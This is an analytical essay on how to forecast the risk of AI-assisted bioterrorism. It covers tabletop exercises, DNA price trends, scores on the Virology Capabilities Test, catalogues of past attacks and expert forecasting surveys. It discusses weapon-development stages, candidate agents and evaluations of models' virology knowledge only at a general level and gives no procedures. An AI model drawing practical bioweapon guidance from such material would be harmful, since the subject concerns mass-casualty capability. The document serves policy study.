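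The fictional virus is based on a natural enterovirus that usually causes mild illness in children. The attackers, a group called KILL-9 in the invented country of Ankovia, wanted an apocalypse and expected to survive it on a well-stocked rural compound. They had trained virologists and plenty of money, and they posed as a biotechnology start-up to buy what they needed.

Two specialists at the consulting firm Deloitte built the model of the epidemic. Severance and colleagues are much more open about the model's inputs than Dark Winter's organisers were, and mark which ones came from data and which they set themselves. The initial rate of 2.4 infections per case came from studies of the natural virus in Canada and the United States in 2022. The modellers based a 40 percent fall in transmission after a month on experience with masks and distancing during Covid. But the exercise's organisers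 themselves chose to assume that a tenth of patients would become severely ill, that no vaccine would arrive until day 400, and that nobody had any immunity.

The exercise's assumptions largely determine its toll of 60 million deaths. It assumes a 40 percent cut in transmission, which leaves each case infecting 1.44 others, so the epidemic keeps growing for a year. If the cut were two-thirds, each case would infect 0.8 others and the epidemic would shrink from the second month. If 5 percent of patients became severely ill instead of 10 percent, roughly half as many would die. The total of 60,206,021 looks precise only because a computer multiplied the assumed values.

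The organisers reported that participants found the scenario realistic and wanted action soon to prevent it. Several described it as the kind of event that security professionals worry about despite an "assumed low probability", but nobody said how low. Severance and colleagues describe no separate review of the plot's plausibility, so the only judgement reported is that of people who had just spent the session working through it. Their judgement has some value, as some of them knew the tools and the DNA trade very well. But they were best qualified to judge whether the biology could work, and only one of the 14 had a job title that mentioned terrorism.

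They also disagreed about how much AI would help. They broadly agreed that only technically sophisticated people could make such a virus today, even with design tools, and many expected this to change soon. Some objected that attackers would still need materials, equipment and tacit knowledge, which AI could not easily supply. The scenario can't settle that argument, because KILL-9 had virologists from the start. To show what AI added, the organisers would have needed a second version in which the same group worked without the tools, and some reason to believe the group would fail in that version.

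Claims tended to become stronger as they were repeated. In their foreword, Moniz and Ischinger wrote that Anthropic had found its latest model could help someone with a basic technical background develop a biological weapon. Anthropic had said in 2025 only that it could no longer rule this out. Euronews (2025) then reported that, according to the group, the threats from AI were "not far off in the future". The participants had judged that existing and emerging tools made such an attack technically feasible, which could be true even if nobody attempted one for decades.

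The players spent the last part of the exercise rating ways to keep design tools out of the wrong hands. They liked managed access best, which means checking who users are before letting them use the most powerful tools. They liked controls on training data least, because so much biological data is already public. David Manheim has suggested similar controls for language models. Opinion on built-in screening was mixed, and one participant said the current tools "aren't very good". Governments may find these ratings useful as expert advice, but the exercise did not test the measures, because its story had only one version, in which none of them was in place.

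### Rehearsing a response

Tabletop exercises can show what officials would face in an attack, but not how likely an attack is. A fire drill similarly can reveal a locked exit, but not how often the building catches fire. O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby (2002), in *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"*, wrote that they had built the exercise to examine what senior policymakers would face "if confronted with a bioterrorist attack". Everything they learned depends on assuming that an attack occurs. An official who treats the result as evidence that one is coming has returned to possibility-based reasoning, although the exercise has made the possibility more vivid.

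Even when exercises are used to test a response, some of their findings only repeat assumptions written into the script. Dark Winter's organisers concluded that an attack could overwhelm hospitals, but they had written the overcrowded wards, the frightened nurses who stayed at home and the riots at vaccination sites into the story. These may have been good guesses, but the players' reactions couldn't show whether real nurses would stay at home.

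Other findings came from outside the script. The vaccine shortage was real, since the players had to work with the actual American stock, and so was the uncertainty about authority. The player acting as attorney general received a summary of federal emergency powers that described the conditions for imposing martial law as "unclear", a problem lawyers could start fixing before anyone fell ill. CIDRAP News' *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002) describes federal and state officials disagreeing about how to contain the epidemic. A former senator played the president and a serving governor defended his own state, so their dispute was probably close to one they would have had in a real crisis.

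Exercises are therefore a good way to find out who believes they are in charge, whether supplies match the plan and whether allies will share. The findings apply to any outbreak of about the same size and speed, whatever its cause. In June 2026 senior health and defence officials in Malaysia rehearsed a plan to have vaccines ready within 100 days of a new outbreak, a quarter of the time allowed in the Munich scenario. *New models of health-defence collaboration*, from CEPI, the vaccine foundation that helped to run the event, cites modelling which suggests that meeting this target for Covid would have saved more than eight million lives. The risk of natural outbreaks is enough to justify that preparation, as Siegrist argued about medicines. To justify a measure that works only against terrorists, such as vetting the users of a design tool, officials also need an estimate of how often terrorists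 will attempt an attack. An exercise that begins with a successful attack cannot provide that estimate.

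## Can the trend in a technology predict the trend in attacks?

Forecasters who have no count of attempted attacks often use a trend they can plot, such as the price of DNA or an AI model's score on a biology test. Their argument was much the same in both periods: as tools become cheaper and easier to use, more people can make a biological weapon, so an attack becomes more likely. The claim about the tools is usually true and easy to check. But a cheaper tool lets more people make a weapon only if they had been held back by not having that tool, and attacks become more likely only if some of those people want to carry one out.

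### From the internet to mail-order DNA

The technologies spreading in the 1990s were the internet and commercial biotechnology. Defense Secretary Cohen expected the spread of information online to lead more countries to develop biological weapons. The information did spread, but the official American count of countries with offensive biological programmes fell by about half between 2001 and 2008. That is the opposite of what Cohen forecast, though the count was too unreliable to prove that any government gave up its weapons.

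Synthetic biology, which aims to make living things easier to design and build, gave the argument better evidence. In 2002 Eckard Wimmer's team at the State University of New York at Stony Brook announced that it had made infectious poliovirus from the published genetic sequence, using DNA ordered by mail. Locking up every sample of a virus might therefore no longer keep it from attackers. The work had taken about three years. In 2003 a team at Craig Venter's institute built a smaller virus that infects only bacteria in about two weeks.

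The cost of sequencing a human genome, or reading its DNA, also fell, from about $100 million in 2001 to about $1,000 by the end of the 2010s. The price of synthesis, or writing DNA, fell perhaps a hundredfold over roughly the same period. The fall in sequencing costs makes the more striking graph, but building a virus from a published sequence requires synthesis.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, traces warnings about new technologies back to the 1980s in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, an article in the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*. Synthetic biology, DNA synthesis, the gene-editing method CRISPR and now AI have each led people to predict "de-skilling", meaning that work that once required experts no longer would.

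The technology improved, but the predicted attacks did not happen. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) observed that some of the key scientific advances of the previous two decades had not reached offensive weapons. Terrorists and cults had used only basic methods, such as putting salmonella in salad bars.

### The "myths" of synthetic biology

Filippa Lentzos had made a fuller case ten years earlier with Catherine Jefferson and Claire Marris, in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014). They listed five "myths":

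- Synthetic biology is de-skilling biology, which helps terrorists.
- The growth of amateur biology gives terrorists new tools and opportunities.
- Cheap mail-order DNA makes dangerous organisms easier to obtain.
- People without expertise could design radically new pathogens.
- Terrorists want biological weapons in order to cause mass casualties.

Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris compared these beliefs with the work professionals and amateurs were doing and with past cases of bioterrorism. They concluded that people who repeated the myths paid attention to materials and digital information but overlooked tacit knowledge and the institutions where scientists learn it. As a result, people took speculation about the future as a description of the present.

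They also linked the myths to how synthetic biologists promoted their field. The field's stated aim was to make biology easier to engineer, so an official who said this had already happened was treating a goal as an achievement. AI companies similarly benefit when people believe their models are powerful, although warning about weapons also invites regulation.

Nobody is known to have carried out a mass-casualty attack with synthetic biology since 2014, which supports the critique. But the articles of 2014 and 2024 share an author and much of their argument, so they are not independent assessments. Lentzos and colleagues also argued in 2024 that more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded if biological weapons were simple to develop. This argument is persuasive for states, several of which tried hard, but weaker for terrorists, because so few groups have made a serious attempt.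 The fifth "myth" was certainly true of Aum Shinrikyo, though one cult is a poor guide to terrorists in general.

### One stage of many

According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, most threat assessments focus on one variable, such as access to instructions, or one stage of a weapon's life cycle, usually the design of the organism. To turn the organism into a weapon, people still have to produce it in quantity, process it, test it and find a way to spread it. Each stage requires different skills, and contamination or poor handling at any of them can ruin the product. Both the American and the Soviet programmes had agents that failed partway through this process.

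Her best example is a Soviet anthrax weapon. The institute in Russia that designed it sent detailed instructions and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, but the factory took five years to produce the weapon. The staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until the designers came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the site took three more years of experiments. An analyst who tracked only the quality of the design would have predicted the weapon years too early.

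The example applies only partly to terrorists. Stepnogorsk had to supply a state's arsenal, while a small group might settle for much less material of much lower quality. The factory also eventually succeeded, so the case shows how long the later stages can take, not that they are impossible. But Soviet officials had money, buildings, trained staff and no police to hide from, and few terrorist groups have any of these advantages.

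Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants analysts to ask which stage a new tool speeds up, whether it also helps at other stages, and what new problems and training needs it creates. She also wants them to watch scientists using AI in real laboratories instead of starting from worst cases.

*The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, only partly meets her demands. It warns that AI and related tools can reduce the expertise, time and cost of making biological weapons, and describes an attacker with "minimal training, only determination and technology". It also considers the later stages, and accepts that laboratories, trained staff and equipment remain barriers, but adds that these "are weakening". Its summary supports this mainly with gaps in oversight, such as disloyal insiders and suppliers who don't check their orders. These are good reasons to improve oversight,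 but AI does not create disloyal insiders, and a gap in oversight does not make laboratory work easier.

The early evidence about chatbots also concerned the first stages of a weapon's life cycle. In 2023 undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked several chatbots how to obtain a dangerous virus. Within an hour they had a list of four that might cause a pandemic and advice on what to do next, but they made nothing. Lentzos and colleagues write that a *Science* news story about the exercise led to many reports, which helped bring the subject to the attention of top policymakers. By the end of that year the British prime minister had warned that AI could make biological weapons easier to build.

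### The Virology Capabilities Test

Researchers have since replaced such demonstrations with large tests. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio designed to measure practical knowledge of virology. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (May 2026) describes the test's 322 questions as tricky problems in troubleshooting, or working out why an experiment failed and how to fix it. Three dozen leading experts each answered a portion of the test and averaged 22 percent. The latest models scored 55 to 61 percent, about as well as teams of top virologists.

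The questions cover methods with both peaceful and harmful uses, but SecureBio left out overtly hazardous material. A high score therefore reflects extensive knowledge of virology laboratory work, not answers to questions about making a weapon.

The experts' average is low partly because of how the test is scored. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that each question presents between four and ten statements, and an answer counts only if it includes every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Suppose a question has six statements and someone judges each correctly 78 percent of the time, independently of the others. That person will get about 22 percent of these questions right (0.78^6). At 90 percent accuracy per statement, the score rises to 53 percent. So the experts could be misjudging about one statement in five, and the best models one in ten. That is still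 a large advantage in a laboratory, where one mistake can spoil an experiment, but it is less dramatic than a score more than twice as high.

A model's score also differs from what a person can achieve with its help. Biology novices who used language models averaged 28 percent on the test in a study that the AI company Scale AI published in February 2026. That was higher than the experts' average but only about half the score of the latest models working alone. The novices may have had older models, which would explain some of the gap. The rest would have to come from the novices, who may have asked the wrong questions or rejected good answers.

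### How fast the scores have risen

The table shows leading models' results on the test. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from *Biological weapons development*, a page on TakeOverBench, an independent website that tracks such results. The 2026 figures come from SecureBio and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

| Date of release or testing | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | 35% |
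| April 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | 44% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 48% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, before release (OpenAI) | 52% |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | about 54% |

GPT-5.5 did better than every expert who had taken the test, but the rise in scores had slowed. The best score rose 9 points in little more than four months, then only 10 points in the next fourteen. Extending the early trend in a straight line from April 2025 would have given a prediction of about 74 percent for June 2026. The trend in the scores was not a reliable guide even to later scores, which are much easier to predict than attacks.

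The 55 to 61 percent that Hindustan Times reported in May 2026 doesn't fit this series, because SecureBio had described 52 percent as its highest result a month earlier. Different versions of the test or different ways of running the models might explain the gap. Adding the higher figures to the table would show a sudden acceleration that may not have happened.

Other tests suggest different rates of progress. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68 percent on World-Class Biology, which covers knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. Biologists with doctorates averaged less than 14 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol improved on GPT-5.5 by about nine points on this test, but by only about two points on the virology test. A writer could therefore argue that progress is fast or that it has stalled by choosing which test to cite.

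The longest published series of test results comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. In 2022, the best models did about 40 percent worse than people with doctorates on the institute's open-ended biology questions. Models overtook these experts at the beginning of 2024 and were about 60 percent ahead in 2025. The experts scored 38 percent, so the best models' scores rose from roughly 23 percent to 61 percent in three years. On troubleshooting, a model first beat the experts in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every leading model the institute tested beat them.

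The institute also found that models could succeed at the parts of a task without succeeding at the whole. They had become good at finding the sequences needed for a plasmid, a small circle of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering, but they struggled to design one from start to finish, sometimes because they joined the sequences in the wrong order. The institute warned against treating its report as a forecast. The report's most quotable trend, a doubling about every eight months, is in the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete and has no direct bearing on biology.

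### The links without a trend line

A rising score on the Virology Capabilities Test means that models are answering questions about practical virology better. Reflection AI notes that the test does not directly measure whether a model is willing to give harmful help, whether anyone could carry out the laboratory work, or how much the model would improve a person's results. The test also does not cover how an attacker would get materials, produce enough of an agent, spread it and avoid arrest, or whether anyone wants to carry out such an attack.

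Researchers have little or no trend data on these other links. One randomised laboratory trial found that language models gave novices no significant help. According to the Hindustan Times, no published experiment has shown that AI can help people make a virus or bacterium that causes disease, and no study has examined whether it could help them keep producing an agent long enough to make a weapon on a large scale.

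Some of these gaps may never close. Researchers who made parts of a biological weapon to see how much AI helped would probably break the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. Writing a quiz is legal and cheap, so most of the data will keep coming from quizzes. In its *2025 in Review*, SecureBio, which made the virology test, says it plans to better understand how advances in AI "translate to actual risk".

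### What the quiet years can hide

The absence of the predicted attacks is strong evidence against using the price of DNA to measure danger. Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme did not fail for lack of money, so there was little reason to expect that lower prices would have saved it. But the absence of attacks is much weaker evidence about the future, because a plot has to get past several barriers, and most of them can disappear without any visible effect.

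In this invented example, a plot has to get past four barriers and has a 5 percent chance of getting past each one. New tools then raise that chance to 90 percent, one barrier at a time. In the table, one group makes an attempt every year.

| Barriers that have fallen | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance of ten years without a successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0006% | more than 99.9% |
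| One | 0.01% | 99.9% |
| Two | 0.2% | 98% |
| Three | 3.6% | 69% |
| Four | 66% | almost zero |

The chance of success rises more than three-hundredfold as the first two barriers fall, yet someone who counts only successful attacks would almost certainly see no change. Even after the third barrier falls, a decade without a successful attack is more likely than not. Once the fourth falls, most attempts succeed. A sceptic who relied on the lack of past attacks would then be wrong, but an alarmed forecaster who saw one barrier fall and expected attacks to follow would have been wrong for decades.

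Hindustan Times reports that in tests of Anthropic's Mythos and Opus models, experts with doctorates who used the models worked much faster and wrote better plans for complex virology experiments than experts who had only the internet. Yet every plan contained a critical error that would have made the experiment fail. The quality of plans can therefore improve clearly while the number of workable plans stays at zero.

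People who warn of an attack can abuse this argument, because it lets them explain away any number of years without one as hidden progress. They can avoid this only by saying in advance which barriers remain and what evidence would show that one had fallen. They also have to allow that some barriers may never fall. If the last barrier is that few people want to kill strangers with disease, better tools may not lower it. Governments can also raise barriers, for instance by requiring companies to check orders for synthetic DNA.

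### The speed of the two trends

DNA prices and test scores are measured in different units, and a price can keep halving while a score can't exceed 100 percent. On the figures above, the cost of sequencing halved about every 13 months for 18 years, while the cost of synthesis took about two and a half years to halve. On the British biology questions, AI models went from well below people with doctorates to well above them in about three years. This was a faster change for someone seeking expert advice than cheaper DNA ever brought to someone trying to build a virus.

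A faster trend leaves less time for evidence to build up. More than twenty years have passed since the poliovirus synthesis without the predicted attacks, which is a reasonable test of the claim that synthetic DNA would soon lead to them. Models have outscored experts on the British questions only since early 2024. Aum Shinrikyo spent about five years on its weapons before the Tokyo subway attack, so a group that began working with a strong model in 2024 might not have finished yet. The lack of AI-assisted biological attacks so far is therefore very weak evidence that they won't happen.

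Research on what people can do with AI also goes out of date quickly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) describes a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts, where one participant pointed out that the studies then shaping policy had appeared in 2024 and used models created in 2022. The organisers of the novice laboratory trial took six months to publish their results, and in that time companies released four new leading models with better biological abilities. The Federation warns policymakers not to assume that an impressive answer means real-world ability or that today's obstacles will last. Both warnings are fair, but an out-of-date study that found no benefit is not evidence that a newer model provides one.

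Access is spreading quickly too. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that models anyone can download trail the leading companies' private models by four to eight months. In November 2026 Reflection AI compared 13 downloadable models on the text-only part of a revised virology test, where experts had averaged 21.1 percent. The best scored 56.4 percent, and Reflection's own model, Beam, scored 52 percent. The company rated Beam's effect on the danger from biological weapons as "Limited", partly because it did not materially add to the threat compared with similar downloadable models. This comparison is a sensible way to judge a single release, but it can miss a trend, because if every company compares its model with the one before, the abilities of downloadable models can rise a long way without any company having to report a material change.

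Rapid progress at one stage may shorten the whole project only slightly. If a group would need three months of reading and 21 months of laboratory work, a model that eliminated the reading time would shorten the project by only an eighth. A model whose advice also prevented half of the failed experiments would save far more time, but forecasters cannot tell from a score on written questions how many failures its advice would prevent.

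## How much does the record of past attacks tell a forecaster?

Forecasters often begin with a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. Bioterrorism has few such cases, and the number depends on what counts as an attack. None is the kind of attack people fear most, so the record's only evidence about such an attack comes from failed attempts, smaller attacks and years without attacks.

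### What counts as an attack

The best-known cases have little in common. In 1984 followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh put salmonella in salad bars in Oregon to influence a local election, making hundreds of people ill but killing nobody. Aum Shinrikyo sprayed biological agents in Tokyo without harming anyone. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people. Since then, several people have mailed ricin, a plant poison, or been caught with it.

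*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti 2025), a report for the research institute GovAI, draws on several catalogues of such cases, each counting different things. The scholar Seth Carus compiled one, Tin and colleagues compiled another, and a third is the Violent Non-State Actor CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) Database.

| Catalogue | What it counts | Total | Obtained a weapon |
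|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN Database | Terrorists' attempts to obtain any CBRN weapon | 581 | 263 |
| CBRN Database | Attempts involving biological agents | 130 | 26 |
| CBRN Database | Attempts by individuals involving biological agents | 48 | 10 |
| Carus | Cases of terrorists interested in biological weapons, twentieth century | 14 | 8 |
| Tin and colleagues | Deaths in biological attacks by terrorists, 1970 to 2019 | 9 | – |

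About one in five attempts to get a biological weapon succeeded according to the CBRN Database, and more than half did according to Carus. Both sources count an attempt as a success if the terrorists got hold of an agent, whether or not they used it. Righetti thinks Carus's figure is too high for his own purposes, and warns that catalogues are more likely to include successes than abandoned plots.

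Including hoaxes would enlarge any count of past attacks, but someone who wants to frighten people by mailing harmless powder with a threatening note needs no knowledge of biology. Ricin plots involve a real poison, but ricin can't spread from person to person, so even a hundred ricin plots would be poor evidence of how often someone will start an epidemic.

Including governments would change the death toll much more. Rhodesia's chemical and biological weapons programme killed hundreds of African nationalists in the 1970s, many times the total for terrorists. Righetti uses a narrower category, studying only "lone wolves", meaning up to five people who take no orders from a state or a terrorist organisation. Bruce Ivins fits this definition, but Aum Shinrikyo, which made the most determined known attempt, was too large.

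The number of attacks that count also depends on the casualty threshold. If an attack has to kill at least ten people, none qualifies, since Tin and colleagues found only nine deaths in all. If it has to kill at least one, the anthrax letters qualify but the Oregon poisonings don't, although the poisonings made far more people ill.

Police and intelligence agencies also know of plots that never reach a catalogue. Righetti found about eight public ricin incidents in the United States this century, or one every three years, but some specialists told him that more than ten people a year intend to use it. If they are right, the public record misses over 95 percent of the interest in ricin. If the gap is similar for other agents, attempts are much more common than they appear, but each one is less dangerous. An attack that killed thousands of people would not have stayed secret, so the hidden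 attempts must have failed. A forecaster who multiplies the number of attempts by 30 to allow for secrecy should therefore also divide each attempt's chance of success by about 30.

### Unable, unwilling or better served by a bomb

For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* (2026), Abi Olvera interviewed biosecurity specialists with decades of laboratory experience, who gave two main reasons why attacks are rare. Biological weapons are hard to make, and they are bad weapons. An attacker can't aim a virus or control when it spreads, and can't vaccinate his own side without giving himself away. For almost any practical goal, a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack is cheaper, quicker and more predictable.

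An empty record could mean that people lack the ability to kill on such a scale, don't want to, or want to but prefer simpler weapons. AI may change their ability without changing what they want or which weapons they prefer. Olvera thinks AI also helps with simpler weapons, so biological weapons have not yet become a better choice by comparison.

Even groups that wanted unconventional weapons preferred simpler ones. Righetti notes that al-Qaeda and ISIS steered their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, which doesn't spread between people the way influenza does. A contagious disease would have threatened their own supporters. This reasoning doesn't apply to someone who wants to kill most of humanity, because a bomb couldn't do that. Aum Shinrikyo proved that such people exist, but a forecaster can't use Olvera's argument about drawbacks and benefits to work out how many there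 are.

Ability is easier to estimate, although two experts whom Olvera consulted reached very different estimates of how many Americans could misuse the genome of a virus. Matt Sharkey of RAND began with about 100,000 academics and doctoral students in biology. Removing those without the skills or equipment left 6,000 to 10,000, and he thought that including private companies could raise this up to threefold. Michael Montague began with 400,000 to 700,000 people. He assumed that one in ten had the most difficult skill, one in ten laboratories had the right equipment, and one person in a hundred could work there unsupervised for long enough, which left 40 to 70 people. The two men disagreed mainly about how hard that skill is and whether anyone would notice a colleague working at night.

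The record's value as evidence depends on how many people have been able to make a dangerous virus. If 20,000 Americans have long had that ability, and none is known to have started an epidemic with one, then few capable people want to. AI that made more people capable would add few attackers. But if only 50 have had the ability, their restraint is hardly any evidence about the many thousands whom AI might add.

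### The Forecasting Research Institute's survey

The best-known forecasts of AI's effect come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. Its organisers call it the largest ever study of expert views on the subject. It included 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. Of the experts, 59 percent said they knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24 percent only biosecurity and 17 percent only laboratory biology. More than three-quarters had a doctorate.

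The institute asked the participants for the risk that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert said 0.3 percent. The participants then forecast the risk again for each of 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a certain level of ability by early 2026.

| Scenario | Median expert's yearly risk |
|---|---|
| No stated change in AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
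| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. Companies would have to keep their strongest models private and prevent users from bypassing the models' restrictions with prompts. Major economies would have to make DNA suppliers check their customers and orders. Not all of these conditions held in early 2026, so the 0.4 percent forecast assumes much stricter rules than existed then.

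Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The experts' forecast of a 1.5 percent risk under that condition may not be their estimate now, because a forecaster who learns that a condition has come true early may change his mind about what it means. If he had imagined that only a very advanced system could match the virologists, he might decide that the test is easier than it looked. He might also decide that AI is moving faster than he thought and raise all his forecasts.

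A later survey by the institute suggests that people did not simply move to the higher number. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists after o3's result was known. Their median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3 percent, even though they could count outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage as well as those that killed 100,000.

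The forecasts varied widely around the median. A quarter of the 77 forecasters gave 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter gave 1 percent or more, at least 200 times as high. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning that a laboratory trial had found no significant benefit to novices from AI. Twenty-six lowered their forecast, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2 percent. When the institute asked them to imagine a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful, the median rose only to 0.7 percent. They evidently thought much of the danger depended on things the trial didn't measure.

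The virologists' forecasts of the trial's results were the least accurate. Their median guess was that 30 percent of novices without AI would complete the main tasks, but fewer than 7 percent did. This counts against Olvera's view that people with laboratory experience give more reassuring assessments, though only 17 virologists answered.

In the later survey, Parry and colleagues also counted laboratory accidents as human-caused outbreaks. A forecast of 0.3 percent on that definition covers more than terrorism, so it should be compared with a record that also includes accidents. Righetti lists the influenza pandemic of 1977 as a possible accidental release. Anyone who accepts that explanation would count one large human-caused epidemic in the past 50 years, although no terrorist attack has caused one in that time.

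### What 31 quiet years can rule out

No terrorist killed thousands of people with disease between the Tokyo sarin attack in 1995 and 2026. If the chance of such an attack is the same each year, the chance of a year without one is one minus the yearly risk. Raising that result to the 31st power gives the chance of 31 years without an attack.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 10 quiet years | Chance of 31 quiet years |
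|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 97% | 91% |
| 1.5% | 86% | 63% |
| 3% | 74% | 39% |
| 10% | 35% | 4% |
| 13% (even odds every five years) | 25% | 1.4% |

Statisticians often reject a value if it would have made the observed result less than 5 percent likely. By that standard, the record rules out only yearly risks above about 9 percent.

That record is strong evidence against the earlier alarms. Franz in 1998 and the panel that reported to Congress in 2008 both thought an attack was likely within about five years. If "likely" means at least even odds, and the danger had stayed that high throughout, the chance of 31 quiet years would have been at most 1.4 percent. If the alarmed experts meant an attack that would kill thousands, they almost certainly overestimated the risk.

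The same record provides little evidence for or against the AI-era forecasts. Someone who considers annual risks of 0.3 and 1.5 percent equally believable, and then sees ten years without an attack, should raise the probability of the lower figure from 50 to only 53 percent. Reaching 95 percent would take about 243 years without an attack. A single attack would raise the probability of the higher figure from 50 to 83 percent, because an attack is five times as likely under that figure.

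Forecasters who want one number instead of a range sometimes use Laplace's rule of succession. It adds one imaginary year with an attack and one without to the real record, giving 1 ÷ 33, or about 3 percent a year. This is ten times the median expert's forecast, but the difference comes largely from the imaginary attack. The rule starts by treating every yearly risk from zero to 100 percent as equally likely, which no one who studies terrorism would do. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, adds only half of each imaginary year and gives 1.6 percent. Starting Laplace's count in 1970 instead of 1995 gives 1.7 percent. The estimate changes this much without any new information about terrorists, so a forecaster should be wary of claims that history shows a 3 percent risk.

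### From a test result to a yearly risk

Because the record is thin, Righetti divides the risk into parts and looks for separate evidence on each. He estimates how many people could afford to try, what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory, what share of those would also succeed outside one, how many would try in a given year, how often a release would become an epidemic, and how many people it would kill. He counts a release as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

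He then imagines that AI passes two tests. In a laboratory trial, it raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus by 10 percentage points. In a planning trial, it helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of national security experts rates as satisfactory. The table gives his central estimates before and after these results, and the last row is their product.

| | Biologists with laboratory doctorates | Science graduates | Others |
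|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Would also succeed outside the laboratory | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try each year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Yearly chance of a release | 0.6% → 1.2% | 0.2% → 3.4% | 0.03% → 1.0% |

Righetti assumes that each release has a 20 percent chance of becoming an epidemic. On that assumption, the yearly risk of an epidemic rises from about 0.15 to 1.1 percent, close to the 0.15 and 1.05 percent from his computer simulation. The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable are graduates and others, who he estimates are much less likely than biologists to attempt an attack.

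The record of past attacks mainly informs the fourth row. A colleague's review of earlier plots found about two science graduates in 30 years who might have switched to a contagious disease if they could have. Righetti takes this as roughly 0.01 attempts per million people a year. Recorded plots to assassinate American presidents give a rate nearer 0.1. He settles on 0.03 for graduates and ten times as much for biologists, who are more likely to think of such an attack and to believe it would work. These are reasonable guesses, but one more case would have raised the review's count by half.

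Righetti also assumes that AI doubles the share of graduates and others who try, since people are more willing to attempt something that looks achievable. If that share stays the same, the calculated risk is about 0.7 percent instead of 1.1. More than a third of the risk after AI therefore depends on a change in motive that neither trial would measure. The planning trial has no separate effect on the result, because he assumes that AI's help with planning would roughly make up for the lower average competence of the newly capable people.

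The figures for ability are just as open to dispute. In Righetti's baseline, 89,000 people worldwide could make a virus and carry out the rest of the plan. Montague's estimate of 40 to 70 Americans becomes around 200 people worldwide when scaled up by Righetti's method. Even if all of them were biologists with the highest rate of intent, the baseline risk would fall to about 0.001 percent a year. Righetti's number should be higher, because Montague counted only people who could use an existing laboratory without supervision, while Righetti also allows for people who set up their own. But that alone is unlikely to explain a more than 400-fold difference.

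Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model. They included Rocco Casagrande, who had taken the test tubes to the White House, and Kathleen Vogel, who wrote *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* Their median forecasts rose from 0.1 to 0.6 percent, slightly below Righetti's. GovAI's web summary presents these lower figures as Righetti's own conclusion. The reviewers' agreement is weaker support than it seems, because they had read Righetti's draft and reasoning before they answered. His estimate also isn't independent of the Forecasting Research Institute's, because he used its survey for some inputs and recruited the superforecasters from the survey's participants.

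Righetti acknowledges the uncertainty in his result. His range for the risk after AI is 0.15 to almost 13 percent a year, and the lower end equals his central estimate for the risk before AI. The model is most useful for showing what people disagree about. For instance, Montague and Righetti disagree about ability. A better laboratory trial could narrow that disagreement, but it could do little to resolve one about intent.

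### Deaths that a short record would miss

Nine deaths in 50 years is fewer than one every five years. Righetti's baseline is an expected 2,000 deaths a year, more than 10,000 times the historical rate. Both figures can be right, because an epidemic with a 0.15 percent chance of occurring each year has a 93 percent chance of not occurring in any given 50 years. Righetti expects such an epidemic to kill about 2.5 million people, so if he is right, an average of past deaths would miss nearly all the danger.

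Deaths from natural epidemics also follow a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that most epidemics kill relatively few people and a handful account for most of the deaths. Most of the sources Righetti compares put the average death toll of an epidemic between 1 million and 4.5 million. Without the rare epidemics that kill more than 100 million, the average falls to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. The forecasters he surveyed thought a human-caused epidemic was much less likely to kill that many than the history of natural ones implies. If they are right, natural epidemics are a poor guide to the worst attacks.

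Even the figure of 2,000 may be too low on Righetti's own assumptions, because it is the median of his simulation results, which run from about 150 to 35,000. The few very high results pull the average above the median, to about 9,000 if the logarithms of the results follow a bell curve. An official comparing this danger with others by expected deaths should use the average.

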